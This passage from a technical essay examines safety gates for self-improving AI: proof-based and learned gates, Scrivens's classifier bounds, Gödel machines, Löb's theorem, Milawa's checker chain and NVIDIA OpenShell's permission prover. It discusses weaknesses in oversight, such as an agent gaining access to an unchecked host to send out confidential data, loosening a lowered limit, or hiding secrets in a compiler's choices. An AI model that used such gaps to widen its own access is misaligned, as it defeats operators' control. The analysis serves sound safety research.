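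Even if the gate misses infinitely many safe programs, the loss can be small if the system can rewrite them in a form that it can prove safe. The second purchasing script needs only a price check before each order. If the script already obeys the rule, the check never blocks anything and the agent places the same orders. The system can rewrite a safe program this way for any rule that a monitor can enforce by blocking an action, which in effect puts an action gate inside the new version. The method does not help with rules about whether a plan is wise or an email is truthful, because no exact check for these exists.

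A gate can also require proof of safety but use ordinary tests to measure quality. In *SEVerA* (2026), a language model writes new agent programs and attaches a formal contract to each call they make to a generative model. Every output the program receives from a call satisfies the contract, whatever the input or the model's weights. Further training can therefore change how useful the agent is without invalidating the proof. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) accepts statistical evidence of improvement in place of a proof.

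In L3M, the gate checks a new tool when the agent loads it. Each tool must be a single expression in a restricted vocabulary, and the gate rejects any tool that adds axioms or leaves a gap in a proof. The gate checks the tool's form before Lean fully processes the code, because processing can run code whose effects a later rejection could not undo. These checks cover what a tool may access, not whether it does its job correctly. Eisenach and colleagues have proved properties of the individual checks, but not that the checks together would contain a malicious tool.

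### Proofs about changes to a neural network

In many AI systems, an update changes millions or billions of weights, and no short piece of code explains what the change will do. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) avoid analysing each update separately by computing a region around the current weights in which every setting meets a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. If a later update leaves the region, their method moves it back to the edge.

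Suppose, for example, that a network has two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, both currently 1, and that its output, *w*₁ + *w*₂, must be at least 1. If each weight may vary between 0.5 and 1.5, the smallest possible output is 1, so every pair of weights in that range is safe. If training then proposes the weights 0.2 and 1.4, their sum is 1.6, which is safe, but 0.2 is outside the range, so the method changes it to 0.5. The guarantee holds however training produced the update, but the method also changes some updates that were already safe.

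For real networks, the method calculates the range of outputs that each range of weights allows, layer by layer. The output ranges become looser as networks get deeper, so the early layers of a deep network may have almost no room to change. A region that contains only the current weights is safe, but it permits no updates. The experiments used small image classifiers and language tasks. In one, the researchers trained a whole image network on the first task and then updated only its last layer.

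The requirement is also an average over a sample, so it needs a margin for sampling error. With 10,000 test examples and 99% confidence, the certified accuracy on the sample must exceed the required accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. The certificate doesn't guarantee a correct answer on any particular input, and high accuracy on a task is much weaker than a proof that an agent will do no harm. *SafeAdapt* (2026) comes somewhat closer to such a proof by applying the method to agents trained by reinforcement learning, with a rule that labels certain actions unsafe in certain situations.

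### Starting with compilers

In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Chlipala suggests beginning with software whose correctness is easy to define. A compiler is correct if every program it produces behaves the same way as its source code. A compiler is also a program, so it can compile itself.

Suppose someone has proved that a compiler's source code describes a correct compiler, and that a first working copy implements it. When that copy compiles the source, it preserves behaviour, so the result is another correct compiler, perhaps a faster one, which can compile the source again. By induction, every later copy is correct too. The original theorem covers all programs, including the compiler itself, so nobody has to find a new proof for each round. The compiler only has to produce one program equivalent to its input, using steps already proved safe, rather than recognise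 every equivalent program.

This would exclude a danger that Ken Thompson described in 1984. A compromised compiler can insert a backdoor into another program and preserve this behavior in later copies of itself, with no sign of it in either program's source code. A backdoored program doesn't behave as its source code specifies, so a compiler that is proved correct can't produce one, provided the proof covers the copy that is running. The CakeML compiler has already achieved verified self-compilation. CompCert can't compile itself because it is written in a different language from the one it compiles.

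The compiler in Chlipala's challenge would go further than these systems. It would look for better versions of the code it compiles by searching large spaces of possible programs on many processors in parallel. Nobody has yet built a verified self-improving compiler on that scale.

Even a compiler's specification can leave gaps, because a source program usually has many correct translations and a rule that permits any of them lets the compiler choose. If several customers share the compiler, it could encode one customer's secret in its choice between two equivalent instructions in another customer's program. The time the compiler takes could also reveal a secret. Chlipala suggests giving the system a menu of fixed behaviours, each already known to be safe, and letting it choose one, once, without using secret information.

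Updates to compilers are easier to check than updates to most AI systems because an improved compiler can produce faster code without changing what the code does. An update that preserves behaviour also preserves every safety property that depends only on behaviour. But a purchasing agent that becomes better at planning has to behave differently, so its designers can't prove that the new version is equivalent to the old one. They must instead state which differences are acceptable. Even an update that only makes the agent faster can affect safety if people rely on having time to review its orders.

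### Which limits still apply to a sound gate

If a gate only has to be sound, self-referential candidates make it reject some improvements but never make it accept a harmful program. The gate rejects the candidate that does the opposite of the verdict because it has no valid proof. That candidate is harmless, but rejecting it loses nothing useful.

Score drift matters more, but only for some kinds of rule. If every accepted version must obey the $20 limit, the hundredth version obeys it too, regardless of what earlier versions were like. A gate that only requires each version to score higher than the last gives no such guarantee. Even a fixed rule protects only what it mentions, so the agent can become worse in other ways without breaking it.

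The theorem about predicting safety across updates does little to limit the gate here, because the gate can wait until the new version exists and require a proof about that version. The result about finite tests still applies in full. A gate that checks a program only on selected inputs can't guarantee the program's behaviour on the rest, no matter how many updates it has judged correctly. Löb's theorem is a separate obstacle for a system that has to prove its own proof methods are trustworthy, but a gate with a fixed proof checker doesn't need such a proof.

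The gate's remaining drawback is that it rejects some useful updates, and the impossibility theorems don't establish how many. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* likewise treats these theorems as bounds on self-improvement, not as proof that it can't happen. The gate should reject few useful updates to an optimised compiler or a small tool with an exact rule. It is likely to reject many more for a large neural network, where designers often can't state the property they want and even a simple requirement can leave most of the network almost unable to change.

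## Learned gates compared with proof-based gates

A learned gate, such as a classifier trained on examples of safe and unsafe updates, can pass useful updates that a proof-based gate must reject, but it will sometimes be wrong. Scrivens tries to measure this trade-off in two papers from 2026, one theoretical and one experimental, and concludes that gates for self-improving systems should rely on verification. In the main comparison, the best possible classifier accepts about 87 safe changes in a million updates, while a verifier accepts about 500,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the gap comes from an assumption that Scrivens applies only to the classifier.

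### Two conditions for an unlimited run

Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the *n*-th proposed change if that change is unsafe, and let *t*ₙ be the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* sets two conditions:

- **Bounded risk:** δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite.
- **Unbounded utility:** *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + … is infinite.

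Bounded risk is a weak condition. If δₙ = 1/(*n* + 1)², the δₙ sum to about 0.64, and a gate that faces an independent unsafe proposal at every step has a 50% chance of never accepting one. The paper calls a system that meets this condition "almost surely safe", which overstates its safety.

The utility condition is also modest. It counts the safe changes a gate accepts, whether or not they improve the system, so a system that made safe changes endlessly without getting better would satisfy it.

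### Why fewer false acceptances mean fewer true ones

A classifier accepts a proposed change if certain features of the change fall in a region *A*. Let *P*⁺ be the distribution of those features among safe changes and *P*⁻ their distribution among unsafe ones. The classifier then accepts a safe change with probability *t* = *P*⁺(*A*) and an unsafe one with probability δ = *P*⁻(*A*). Scrivens assumes that the two distributions overlap, meaning that any region with positive probability under *P*⁺ also has positive probability under *P*⁻.

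Let Λ(*x*) be the likelihood ratio, the number of times likelier the features *x* are for a safe change than for an unsafe one. Then *t* is the integral of Λ over *A* with respect to *P*⁻. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, gives for any α > 1

*t* ≤ (∫ Λ^α d*P*⁻)^(1/α) × δ^(1 − 1/α).

The first factor does not depend on the gate. If we call this factor *C* and write β for 1 − 1/α, the bound becomes *t* ≤ *C*δ^β. So as a gate's false acceptances approach zero, its true acceptances must approach zero too.

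Suppose the features reduce to a single score that follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in each group, and the two averages are 1 apart (a *separation* of 1). With α = 3, *C* is about 2.72 and β is 2/3. If the designers let the risk shrink as δₙ = 1/*n*², then *t*ₙ is at most 2.72/*n*^(4/3), and these bounds add up to less than 10 over an infinite run. The gate will therefore accept fewer than ten safe changes on average, and then improvement stops. Improvement also stops for any budget *c*/*n*^*p* with *p* > 1, as long as the integral of Λ^α is finite for some α above *p*/(*p* − 1).

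This argument does not cover budgets that shrink more slowly. The sum of 1/(*n* ln² *n*) is finite, but raising each term to a power below 1 makes the sum infinite, so the bound no longer forces a halt. Scrivens concedes that the best classifier may then meet both conditions. It does for bell curves, because *t*ₙ exceeds δₙ by a factor that grows faster than any power of ln *n*. The theorem therefore rules out classifiers only for one family of risk budgets. Scrivens calls that family the practically relevant one, with some justification. For example, the statistical gate that Wu and colleagues built allots its *k*-th test an error level proportional to 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)].

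### A million updates

No real system runs forever, so the finite version of the result matters more. Suppose there are a million updates and the δₙ may add up to at most 1. It is best to spread the risk evenly, at one in a million per update. With a separation of 1, the classifier must then set its threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score, which is 3.75 above the average safe score. About 87 safe changes in a million score that high. A verifier that never accepts an unsafe change and accepts half of the safe ones would accept 500,000 in a million.

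The 87 depends heavily on the separation, as the same formula shows.

| Separation | Most safe changes a classifier can accept in a million |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 2,900 |
| 3 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 230,000 |
| 4.75 | 500,000 |

Scrivens measured separations between 0.06 and 0.09 in three simulated robots, so the top row is realistic for the features in those experiments. But separation depends on how much the gate observes. If a gate adds up the scores from *k* independent tests of each candidate, and each test has a separation of 1, the combined separation is √*k*. Twenty-three tests give about 4.8, which is enough to accept more than half of the safe changes within the same risk budget. Independence is hard to achieve, and tests that miss the same problems add little to one another. Still, the ceiling is low because the gate has little evidence about each update, and a gate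 can collect more.

### A verifier that measures distance

Scrivens's verifier accepts a change if it is too small to cross a known safety margin. In the main experiment, a neural network with 240 parameters steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. Let θ₀ be a version of the network that never hits an obstacle in a fixed set of 100 trips, and let *m* be the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle on those trips. The verifier also needs a *Lipschitz constant* *L*, a number such that moving the parameters a distance *x* shifts the robot's path by at most *Lx*.

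The verifier accepts a new version θ exactly when its distance from θ₀ is less than *r* = *m*/*L*, so the accepted versions form a ball around θ₀. With *m* = 0.326 and *L* = 44.57, the radius *r* is about 0.0073. For any version in the ball, the path shifts by less than *m*, so the robot cannot reach an obstacle on any of the 100 trips. The check takes 0.01 milliseconds, while simulating the trips takes 410 milliseconds.

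The guarantee covers only those 100 trips. Scrivens fairly replies that a classifier is also tied to the situations in its training data. Still, zero false acceptances on the 100 trips does not rule out a collision on another trip.

### Eighteen classifiers and one small controller

In the classifier experiments, Scrivens changed the controller by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every parameter. About 19% of such changes left a safe controller safe. Of the three purpose-built gates among the eighteen, one kept a false acceptance rate of 0.37 throughout, and the other two accepted unsafe changes more often, on average, than safe ones. The other fifteen were standard classifiers, such as random forests and neural networks, which received 13 summary features, all 240 parameters, or both. A deep network that classified its training examples perfectly still accepted many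 unsafe changes.

All eighteen classifiers failed the two conditions, but the experiment made failure almost certain because any constant error rate above zero breaks the risk condition. The trials show that these classifiers were poor at this task, but not what a good classifier could do if its designers tightened the threshold over time.

The verifier accepted 500 of 500 proposals with no false acceptances. But those proposals used noise with a standard deviation of 0.00033, thirty times smaller than the noise used for the classifiers. At the classifiers' noise level, a typical change has a length of about 0.155, or 21 times the radius of the verifier's ball, and the verifier's chance of accepting one is below one in a million. When Scrivens tested the verifier at that level, it accepted nothing. In the same trial, a gate that fully simulated each proposal accepted dozens of safe changes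 and no unsafe ones.

At the smaller noise level, every proposal fell inside the ball and was therefore safe on the 100 trips, so a gate that accepted everything would have scored the same. The theory paper lists the situation where all proposed changes are safe among the cases where "no gate is needed at all". The proof was still useful because the designers learned from it that they were in that situation.

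### Where the advantage comes from

The ball contains safe changes and no unsafe ones. Under the overlap assumption, no such region exists. If the assumption held for the parameters themselves, the ball could not exist, because it is an acceptance region and the theorem applies to every acceptance region, however the designers found it.

The assumption that safe and unsafe settings overlap is false for the parameters themselves. Scrivens defines safety as a fixed function of the parameters, so each setting is either safe or unsafe, never both. Overlap can arise only when a gate receives a summary of the parameters. For example, suppose a change to two weights is safe exactly when the first weight stays below 1. A gate that reads both weights can classify every change correctly, but safe and unsafe changes may produce identical inputs to a gate that reads only the second.

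The theorem can therefore apply to the classifiers given 13 summary features, but not to those given all 240 parameters. The latter failed because they had not learned in training where the boundary was, not because failure was mathematically necessary.

This also accounts for the gap between 87 and 500,000. The verifier's figure assumes a region that contains half of the safe changes and none of the unsafe ones. With the same region, the classifier's ceiling is also at least 500,000, at no risk. A classifier whose only feature is the distance from θ₀, with its threshold at *r*, accepts the same changes as the verifier, so none of the numerical advantage comes from the proof itself.

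The proof adds a reason to believe, before any unsafe change turns up, that the threshold is in the right place. To be 95% confident from testing alone that a gate's false acceptance rate is below one in a million, its designers would have to try about three million unsafe changes and see no errors. Labelling that many would take two weeks at 410 milliseconds per simulation. Scrivens also sampled 200 changes inside the ball and found them all safe, but on its own that result shows only that fewer than about 1.5% of changes there are unsafe.

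### Estimated constants and shrinking margins

The proof holds only if *L* is not too low. For the 240-parameter controller, Scrivens tried 300 small changes, took the largest effect per unit of distance, and multiplied it by 2.5 to get 44.57. Mathematical bounds for controllers of the same size are 112 and 141. Such bounds can be too cautious, so the estimate may be right, but the ball in the main experiment is about three times as wide as those bounds justify. Scrivens also reports balls based on provable bounds for networks of up to 17,408 parameters, and the radius at that size is 0.00003.

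The certified regions of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues need no estimated constant, but they leave a deep network little room to change.

A single ball also limits how far the system can improve. When Scrivens searched for the best controller inside one ball, performance rose by about 3% and the search ended near the edge. The verifier could meet the utility condition by accepting changes inside that ball forever, even with almost nothing left to gain. Further progress requires *chaining*, in which the designers run the full safety test on the new version, measure its margin, and draw a new ball around it.

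How far a chain can go depends on the margins. In one task, a simulated arm reached for a target, and the margin roughly doubled over ten balls. But "safe" there meant scoring above a threshold on the task, so any improvement also widened the margin. When Scrivens added obstacles, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 and the last five balls brought no visible gain. If each radius is half the one before, the chain cannot travel more than twice the first radius, however many changes the gate accepts. Scrivens acknowledges that margins can shrink towards zero, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that chaining makes safe improvement "unbounded".

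One of the five repeats with obstacles also produced 6 false acceptances in 400 checks. A sound verifier produces none, so some assumption failed in that run, most likely the estimate of *L*.

### Tests on language models

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* applies the verifier to GPT-2, a small language model, with its original weights frozen and 147,456 trainable adapter weights added. The model counts as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts held-out text, stays below twice its starting value. This criterion tests quality, so a model that wrote dangerous instructions fluently would pass.

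The paper reports that the verifier accepts 0.352 of safe changes, which matches the sample counts. Scrivens drew 50 changes inside the ball, all of them safe, and 100 outside it, of which 92 were safe, and 50/(50 + 92) is 0.352. Drawing 500 inside would have raised the figure to about 0.84 if all of them were safe, so the figure is weak evidence of how many of the changes that training produces would pass.

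Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the length of the adapter's weight vector, so the radius did not come from the proof either. Dividing the margin by the estimated constant would have given about 97. Eight of the samples outside the ball were unsafe. If any of them lay within 97 of the ball's center, the estimated constant was too low and the gate was sound only because of the cap.

The largest experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, for 200 steps. Scrivens approved a step without testing if it stayed inside the ball, and otherwise ran a safety test of ten adversarial prompts. Of the 200 steps, 158 stayed inside. The other 42, about a fifth, were tested and passed, and each became the centre of a new ball. By the end, the adapter weights had moved 234 times the radius of one ball.

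Ten prompts are a weak definition of safety, and Scrivens presents the run as a trial of the mechanism, not of the test. A second run used 50 prompts. The ball approved 151 steps, the test rejected 20 of the remaining 49, and the final model failed one of the 50 prompts, so it counted as unsafe. Scrivens still claims that the gate guarantees zero false acceptances whichever test defines safety. But a gate that starts from a safe model and accepts only safe changes cannot end with an unsafe one, so either the starting model was already unsafe by this test, a rejected change stayed in the model, or the ball approved an unsafe change.

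The last possibility is real because the margin in these runs appears to be the share of prompts that the model passed. A tiny change in the weights can turn a refusal into an answer and make that share jump, so the share has no Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights.

### Gates that gather more evidence

Statistical gates test updates rather than prove them safe, and they avoid Scrivens's ceiling by testing each candidate more heavily. Wu and colleagues fix a total error budget, give each update a share of it, and accept an update only when fresh tests show, within that share, that it beats the current version. They prove a limit much like Scrivens's. If the evidence from any one attempt can favour a candidate only up to a fixed strength, the gate will accept only finitely many updates.

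Lifting the cap requires only modestly more testing, because the number of tests grows logarithmically as the allowed error level shrinks. Suppose an update raises the average score by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the total error budget is 5%, and the gate should accept such an update at least half the time. By their formula, about 2,600 paired tests are enough for the tenth candidate and about 8,100 for the millionth.

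Smaller gains take more tests to confirm, and an improvement of 0.01 needs a hundred times as many as one of 0.1. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that a gate of this kind has a performance ceiling that depends on the method of checking and on evaluation error. In their analysis, an agent near the top of its scale has only small gains left, and confirming them can take more and more evaluation. They also give an alternative rule that can exceed the original ceiling by measuring each candidate's own losses on tasks the agent used to handle well, instead of assuming the largest loss the rule allows.

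The approach works in small trials. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of a program tuning its own numerical settings. When the program adopted whatever looked better in a quick screening, it made at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the runs. With the statistical gate, it made none and ended with slightly better settings, but needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. A simpler gate that gave every test the same 5% error level did as well with slightly fewer evaluations. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, built a coding agent around gates with a fixed error budget. With all its mechanisms, which also include search and self-repair, the agent solved 28 of 52 software tasks with one underlying model, up from 24, and 34 with another, up from 29.

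These guarantees apply to an average score, so an update that helps on nearly every task but causes a disaster on one in a million can still pass. Wu and colleagues state that their result "does not bound catastrophic tail losses". A proof that covers every input can rule out such a disaster, if the designers can write down what counts as one.

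## Letting the system replace its gate when it can prove the new one safe

A gate that nobody may change becomes outdated. The stored permission checks became unsafe when a new kind of permission appeared, and HAWK's designers withdrew it after an AI model found a better attack. People can replace the gate, but a system that improves faster than they can review it would spend much of its time under an outdated one. Some designs therefore relax premise 2 and let the system install a new gate after proving it safe. Whether this works depends on what the system must prove. It can often prove that a new gate permits nothing the old one forbade, but it generally cannot prove that everything a successor concludes will be true, even if the successor reasons exactly as it does.

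### The Gödel machine

The most radical design of this kind allows any part of its own software to be rewritten. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical machine whose starting program contains a problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program itself, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible future.

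The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs about them. It can build proofs only from axioms, valid inferences and recorded facts about the machine's own memory, so an invalid proof never forms. A rewrite runs only when its proof ends in a *target theorem*, which in essence reads:

utility of switching to the rewrite at time *t* > utility of leaving the program as it is.

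The rewrite may then replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. Leaving the program as it is includes continuing to search, so an accepted rewrite is also better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, assuming the axioms are consistent. Any statement can be proved from inconsistent axioms, so they would justify any rewrite. Axioms that are consistent but wrong about the environment can also yield a valid proof that a harmful rewrite is useful.

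The Gödel machine ignores every improvement it cannot prove. Schmidhuber replies that humans cannot do much either if no proof exists, but people routinely adopt improvements based on tests, as do the coding agents named after the machine. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues aim only to approximate the optimal machine, and they found that an agent's coding score poorly predicts its potential for further self-improvement.

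Schmidhuber argues that one proof is enough to approve a new proof searcher, without a further judge for its later approvals and another for that judge, because the target theorem already covers all the later rewrites that the change affects. That proof therefore has to establish a great deal. In Schmidhuber's example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the brief effort of switching. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good, and all the machine can establish about them in advance is that each will come with a proof. It needs a way to infer "this rewrite is useful" from "the axioms prove that this rewrite is useful".

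### Löb's theorem

Let *T* be a formal logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, with proofs that a computer can check. *T* can then express statements about its own proofs, by coding them as numbers. Write □φ for "*T* proves φ". Löb's theorem, from 1955, is short:

If *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means that if *T* proves φ, then φ is true. Anyone who trusts *T* believes this for every φ, but *T* can prove it only when it can already prove φ itself.

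The proof uses a self-referential sentence *L*, constructed by Gödel's methods, that *T* proves equivalent to □*L* → φ, or in words, "if *T* proves this sentence, then φ". Suppose *T* proves □φ → φ.

1. *T* proves □*L* → □(□*L* → φ), because *L* is equivalent to □*L* → φ.
2. *T* proves □*L* → □□*L*, because *T* can verify that any proof of *L* is a proof.
3. Combining these, *T* proves □*L* → □φ.
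4. By the supposition, □φ → φ, so *T* proves □*L* → φ.
5. That statement is equivalent to *L*, so *T* proves *L*.
6. *T* can verify this proof too, so *T* proves □*L*.
7. Steps 4 and 6 together give φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent logic cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Now suppose the purchasing agent reasons in *T* and may install a successor only after proving that every order the successor places will be safe. The successor also reasons in *T*, and places an order *a* only after proving that *a* is safe. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove

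the successor places *a* → □Safe(*a*).

To approve the successor, it has to prove

the successor places *a* → Safe(*a*).

If *T* is sound and some orders are unsafe, the gap cannot be closed in the natural way, by proving □Safe(*a*) → Safe(*a*) in *T* for every possible order *a*. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove every order safe, including an order for a million dollars' worth of stolen data.

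The agent does not have this difficulty with the earlier script that checks each price against the $20 limit, because that script's code enforces the limit whether or not *T*'s conclusions are true. The obstacle arises when the agent can establish only that a successor will have proved its choices safe.

### Ever weaker successors, or trust without proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", which build successors on the same pattern as themselves. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines trust between such agents as a formal proof that the conclusions of later agents will be true.

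An agent can have that proof if its successor uses a weaker logic. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ with the added assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in *T*₃ can vouch for a successor that reasons in *T*₂, which can vouch for one in *T*₁, which can vouch for one in *T*₀. The *T*₀ agent can't vouch for a successor in this way. Starting with *T*₁₀₀₀ allows more replacements before the sequence ends, but each version must still use a weaker logic than the one before, even though it is meant to be an improvement.

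The alternative is to let the agent trust a successor that uses the same logic, without proving that the successor is safe. Designers can't add this trust as an axiom because, by Löb's theorem, a logic that assumes everything it proves is true can prove 0 = 1. They would have to program the agent to install such successors without a proof, and a gate that required one would reject them.

The agent can't avoid the choice by predicting and checking each of its successor's actions if the successor is more capable, as Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares explained in 2015. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's every move would already be as smart, so it has to reason about the successor in general terms. Fallenstein and Soares called this *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. They used formal proof as a model of such reasoning but thought it unlikely that real agents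 would rely on proof alone. The obstacle is therefore a limit on one way of approving successors, and doesn't imply that current systems will fail in any particular way.

### Keeping the logic fixed

A comment on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggests that the agent prove only that its successor takes no action without a proof in *T* that the action is safe, and builds no successor that lacks these restrictions. Both are facts about the successor's code, so the agent never has to prove □Safe(*a*) → Safe(*a*). Löb's theorem therefore doesn't stop it, and the logic doesn't weaken from one version to the next.

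The drawback, as the commenter acknowledges, is that no successor can ever improve the logic. The agent proves that every action will have a proof in *T*, but the designers still have to supply the missing step by judging, from outside the system, that what *T* proves is true. For a logic as well studied as ordinary arithmetic, that is a small assumption compared with those about the compiler, the hardware and the rules themselves. A gate with a fixed proof checker divides the work in the same way.

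This limitation seems acceptable for a gate. A stronger logic would let the system prove a few more programs safe, but purchasing rules rarely depend on statements that ordinary arithmetic can't prove or disprove.

### A chain of proof checkers

Fixing the logic doesn't require fixing the program that checks proofs. Milawa, a theorem prover, replaces its own checker ten times as it starts up. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe an original checker of about 800 lines that accepts only proofs with every basic step written out. It is simple enough to analyse, but the proofs are enormous. A command called "switch" installs a new checker once the current one has accepted a proof of this claim:

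For everything the new checker accepts as a proof, there is a fully written-out proof of the same conclusion that the original checker accepts.

The claim is that the new checker accepts only what the original could have accepted. This does not mention truth, so proving it never requires the step from □φ to φ. The comparison is always with the original checker, not the immediate predecessor, so the eleventh checker is as trustworthy as the first.

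On the website Kookamara, Davis describes the chain as using A to verify B, B to verify C, and so on. Suppose checker 2 has accepted the proof about checker 3. Milawa has already established that whatever checker 2 accepts has a full proof in the original system, so the claim about checker 3 has such a proof too, even if it would be too long for anyone to write out.

The added shortcuts save a lot of time and memory. Checker 2 has 26 of them, one of which replaces eight basic steps, and the proof that checker 2 is acceptable takes up 1.7 gigabytes. Davis and Myreen compared the checkers on one moderately difficult theorem. An attempt to write out the proof in full failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. Checker 2 took almost nine hours to check its version, and checker 11 took less than three minutes.

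The claim to be proved is about a mathematical definition of the new checker, so Milawa's kernel compiles the program from that same definition. Otherwise a system could prove one checker acceptable and install another. Davis and Myreen also point out that it would be safe to install a checker that accepts no proofs. Milawa could then prove nothing new, including that a better checker was acceptable, so a system that replaces its gate by proof can follow every rule and still leave itself unable to replace the gate again.

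Davis and Myreen proved the soundness of Milawa's logic in a separate prover, HOL4, rather than in Milawa itself. They also used HOL4 to prove that the kernel implements the logic and that the underlying machine code runs the kernel correctly. Their result depends on HOL4, on a model of the processor and on a few hundred lines of unverified start-up code.

### Lowering a spending limit, then raising it

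Comparing two sets of rules is often easier than comparing two proof checkers. Let *G*₁₀₀ be the company's spending gate, which accepts spend(*n*) when *s* + *n* ≤ 100, and suppose the agent proposes to replace it with *G*₈₀. The new gate is at least as strict if there are no values of *s* and *n* for which

*s* + *n* ≤ 80 and *s* + *n* > 100.

No number is both at most 80 and greater than 100, so the proof is finished, whoever proposed the change.

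This covers single verdicts. It extends to sequences of payments only if the new gate also takes over the old record and updates it in the same way. If *G*₈₀ restarts from *s* = 0 when the company has already spent $70, total spending can reach $150, although the new limit is lower. If the record carries over, then by induction *G*₁₀₀ would also have allowed every sequence of payments that *G*₈₀ allows.

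A stricter gate can be worse than the one it replaces. If recorded spending is $90 when the limit falls to $80, *G*₈₀ refuses to record a $5 refund because the new total of $85 would still exceed the limit. This refusal is only a nuisance, but where refusing an action can cause damage, the designers need a separate proof that the new refusals are safe.

Suppose the agent next proposes *G*₁₂₀. The same check against the current limit of $80 now finds a case, *s* = 70 and *n* = 40, where the new gate accepts a payment that the old one rejects. This shows that the change goes beyond what the existing rule allows, but not that a limit of $120 is dangerous. Neither gate contains information about whether the company is willing to risk the extra money. The agent may have a good argument for the change, perhaps that prices have risen, but a person has to accept it.

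Whether the update gate should accept a proposal to raise the limit from $80 to $95 depends on what it compares the proposal with. The new limit is looser than the current one but stricter than the $100 that people originally approved. If the gate compares each proposal with the current rule, the system can only lower the limit on its own, so a temporary precaution stays until a person removes it. If the gate compares proposals with an approved maximum, the system can raise or lower the limit freely up to $100. This is more convenient, but it also lets the system undo a precaution. If staff lowered the limit to $80 because of fraud, they need to lower the maximum as well.

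A proof that a rewritten rule changes no verdicts must show that the new rule accepts everything the old one accepted and nothing else. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a verifier for CEL, a language for writing policy rules, that can check whether a policy refactored by an AI still behaves like the original. AWS has an open-source tool that compares two sets of Cedar policies. Such tools must model the machine's actual arithmetic, because the 64-bit overflow described earlier makes *s* + *n* ≤ 100 a different rule from *n* ≤ 100 − *s*.

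### NVIDIA's permission prover

NVIDIA applies these comparisons in OpenShell, which runs AI agents in sandboxes and blocks network requests that no rule permits. According to NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, when OpenShell blocks a request, the agent can propose a narrow new rule, such as permission for one program to write to one folder on GitHub. A developer outside the sandbox then approves or rejects the rule. Every such proposal loosens the rules, so the question is how much of the developer's review a proof can replace.

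A draft change from May 2026 would let a proof replace the developer in some cases. Its author, zredlined (2026), in *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop*, has a prover ask whether the new rule would do any of four things:

- let a program reach the network addresses from which cloud machines obtain credentials;
- let a program whose traffic OpenShell can't inspect reach a host for which the agent holds a credential;
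- give a program access with a credential to a host it could not reach that way before;
- add a new type of request, such as writing, where a program already had access with a credential.

By default, a person decides every case. If the operator has turned on automatic approval, OpenShell installs the rule in about a second when all four answers are "no" and sends the proposal to a person when any answer is "yes". In a demonstration, OpenShell automatically allowed an agent to read a public file on GitHub but held its request to write to a repository for review. A script stood in for the reviewer.

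The draft calls a change with no findings "provably safe under the model", but the prover has established only that none of the four listed things will happen. A change that allows access to a new host without a credential passes, even though it loosens the restrictions and an agent could send confidential data it has read to that host. The proof can be correct and the approval still a mistake, because the list is a specification and may be incomplete.

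Comparing a proposed policy with an approved maximum gives a clearer guarantee. In a design note for OpenShell, a solver checks whether the policy allows any action that the maximum does not. An action is a combination of details such as program, host, port, method and path. If the solver shows that no such action exists, the proposal stays within the maximum. Otherwise it returns an example, such as a request to post to an administrative page. The reviewer can then judge a specific action without relying on the agent's account. Another OpenShell note makes it a principle that the agent may explain its request, but the prover works out independently what the change would permit.

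A prototype followed in June 2026, described in *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover* (zredlined, 2026). It covers raw network connections and two kinds of web traffic that OpenShell can inspect. It does not yet model rules that deny access, restrictions on search parameters, or calls to external tools through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. When a policy uses any of these, the prototype reports that it can't evaluate the policy, which blocks automatic approval. It also treats permission for a raw connection as broader than permission for web requests to the same host, because OpenShell can't check the method or path of raw traffic.

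The prototype can also compare a proposal with the current policy and score the added access, so that a small, exact permission fits within a budget and a broad one triggers review. The score reflects a judgement about acceptable risk and does not prove that the change is safe. Unless the budget also counts earlier permissions, many small ones could add up to a large increase in access.

Both changes were drafts. NVIDIA's product page for *OpenShell* now describes a prover that can either show that an agent's modelled permissions stay within the operator's boundaries or identify a specific action that exceeds them.

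### Which changes a proof can approve

All of these proofs compare a proposed change with something people have already approved, so they are strong enough to authorise some changes but irrelevant to others.

| Proposed change | What a proof can establish | Is a proof enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the limit from $100 to $80 | The new gate accepts nothing the old one would reject, and the record carries over | Yes, if refusals are safe |
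| Rewrite a rule without changing its verdicts | Both versions accept the same requests | Yes |
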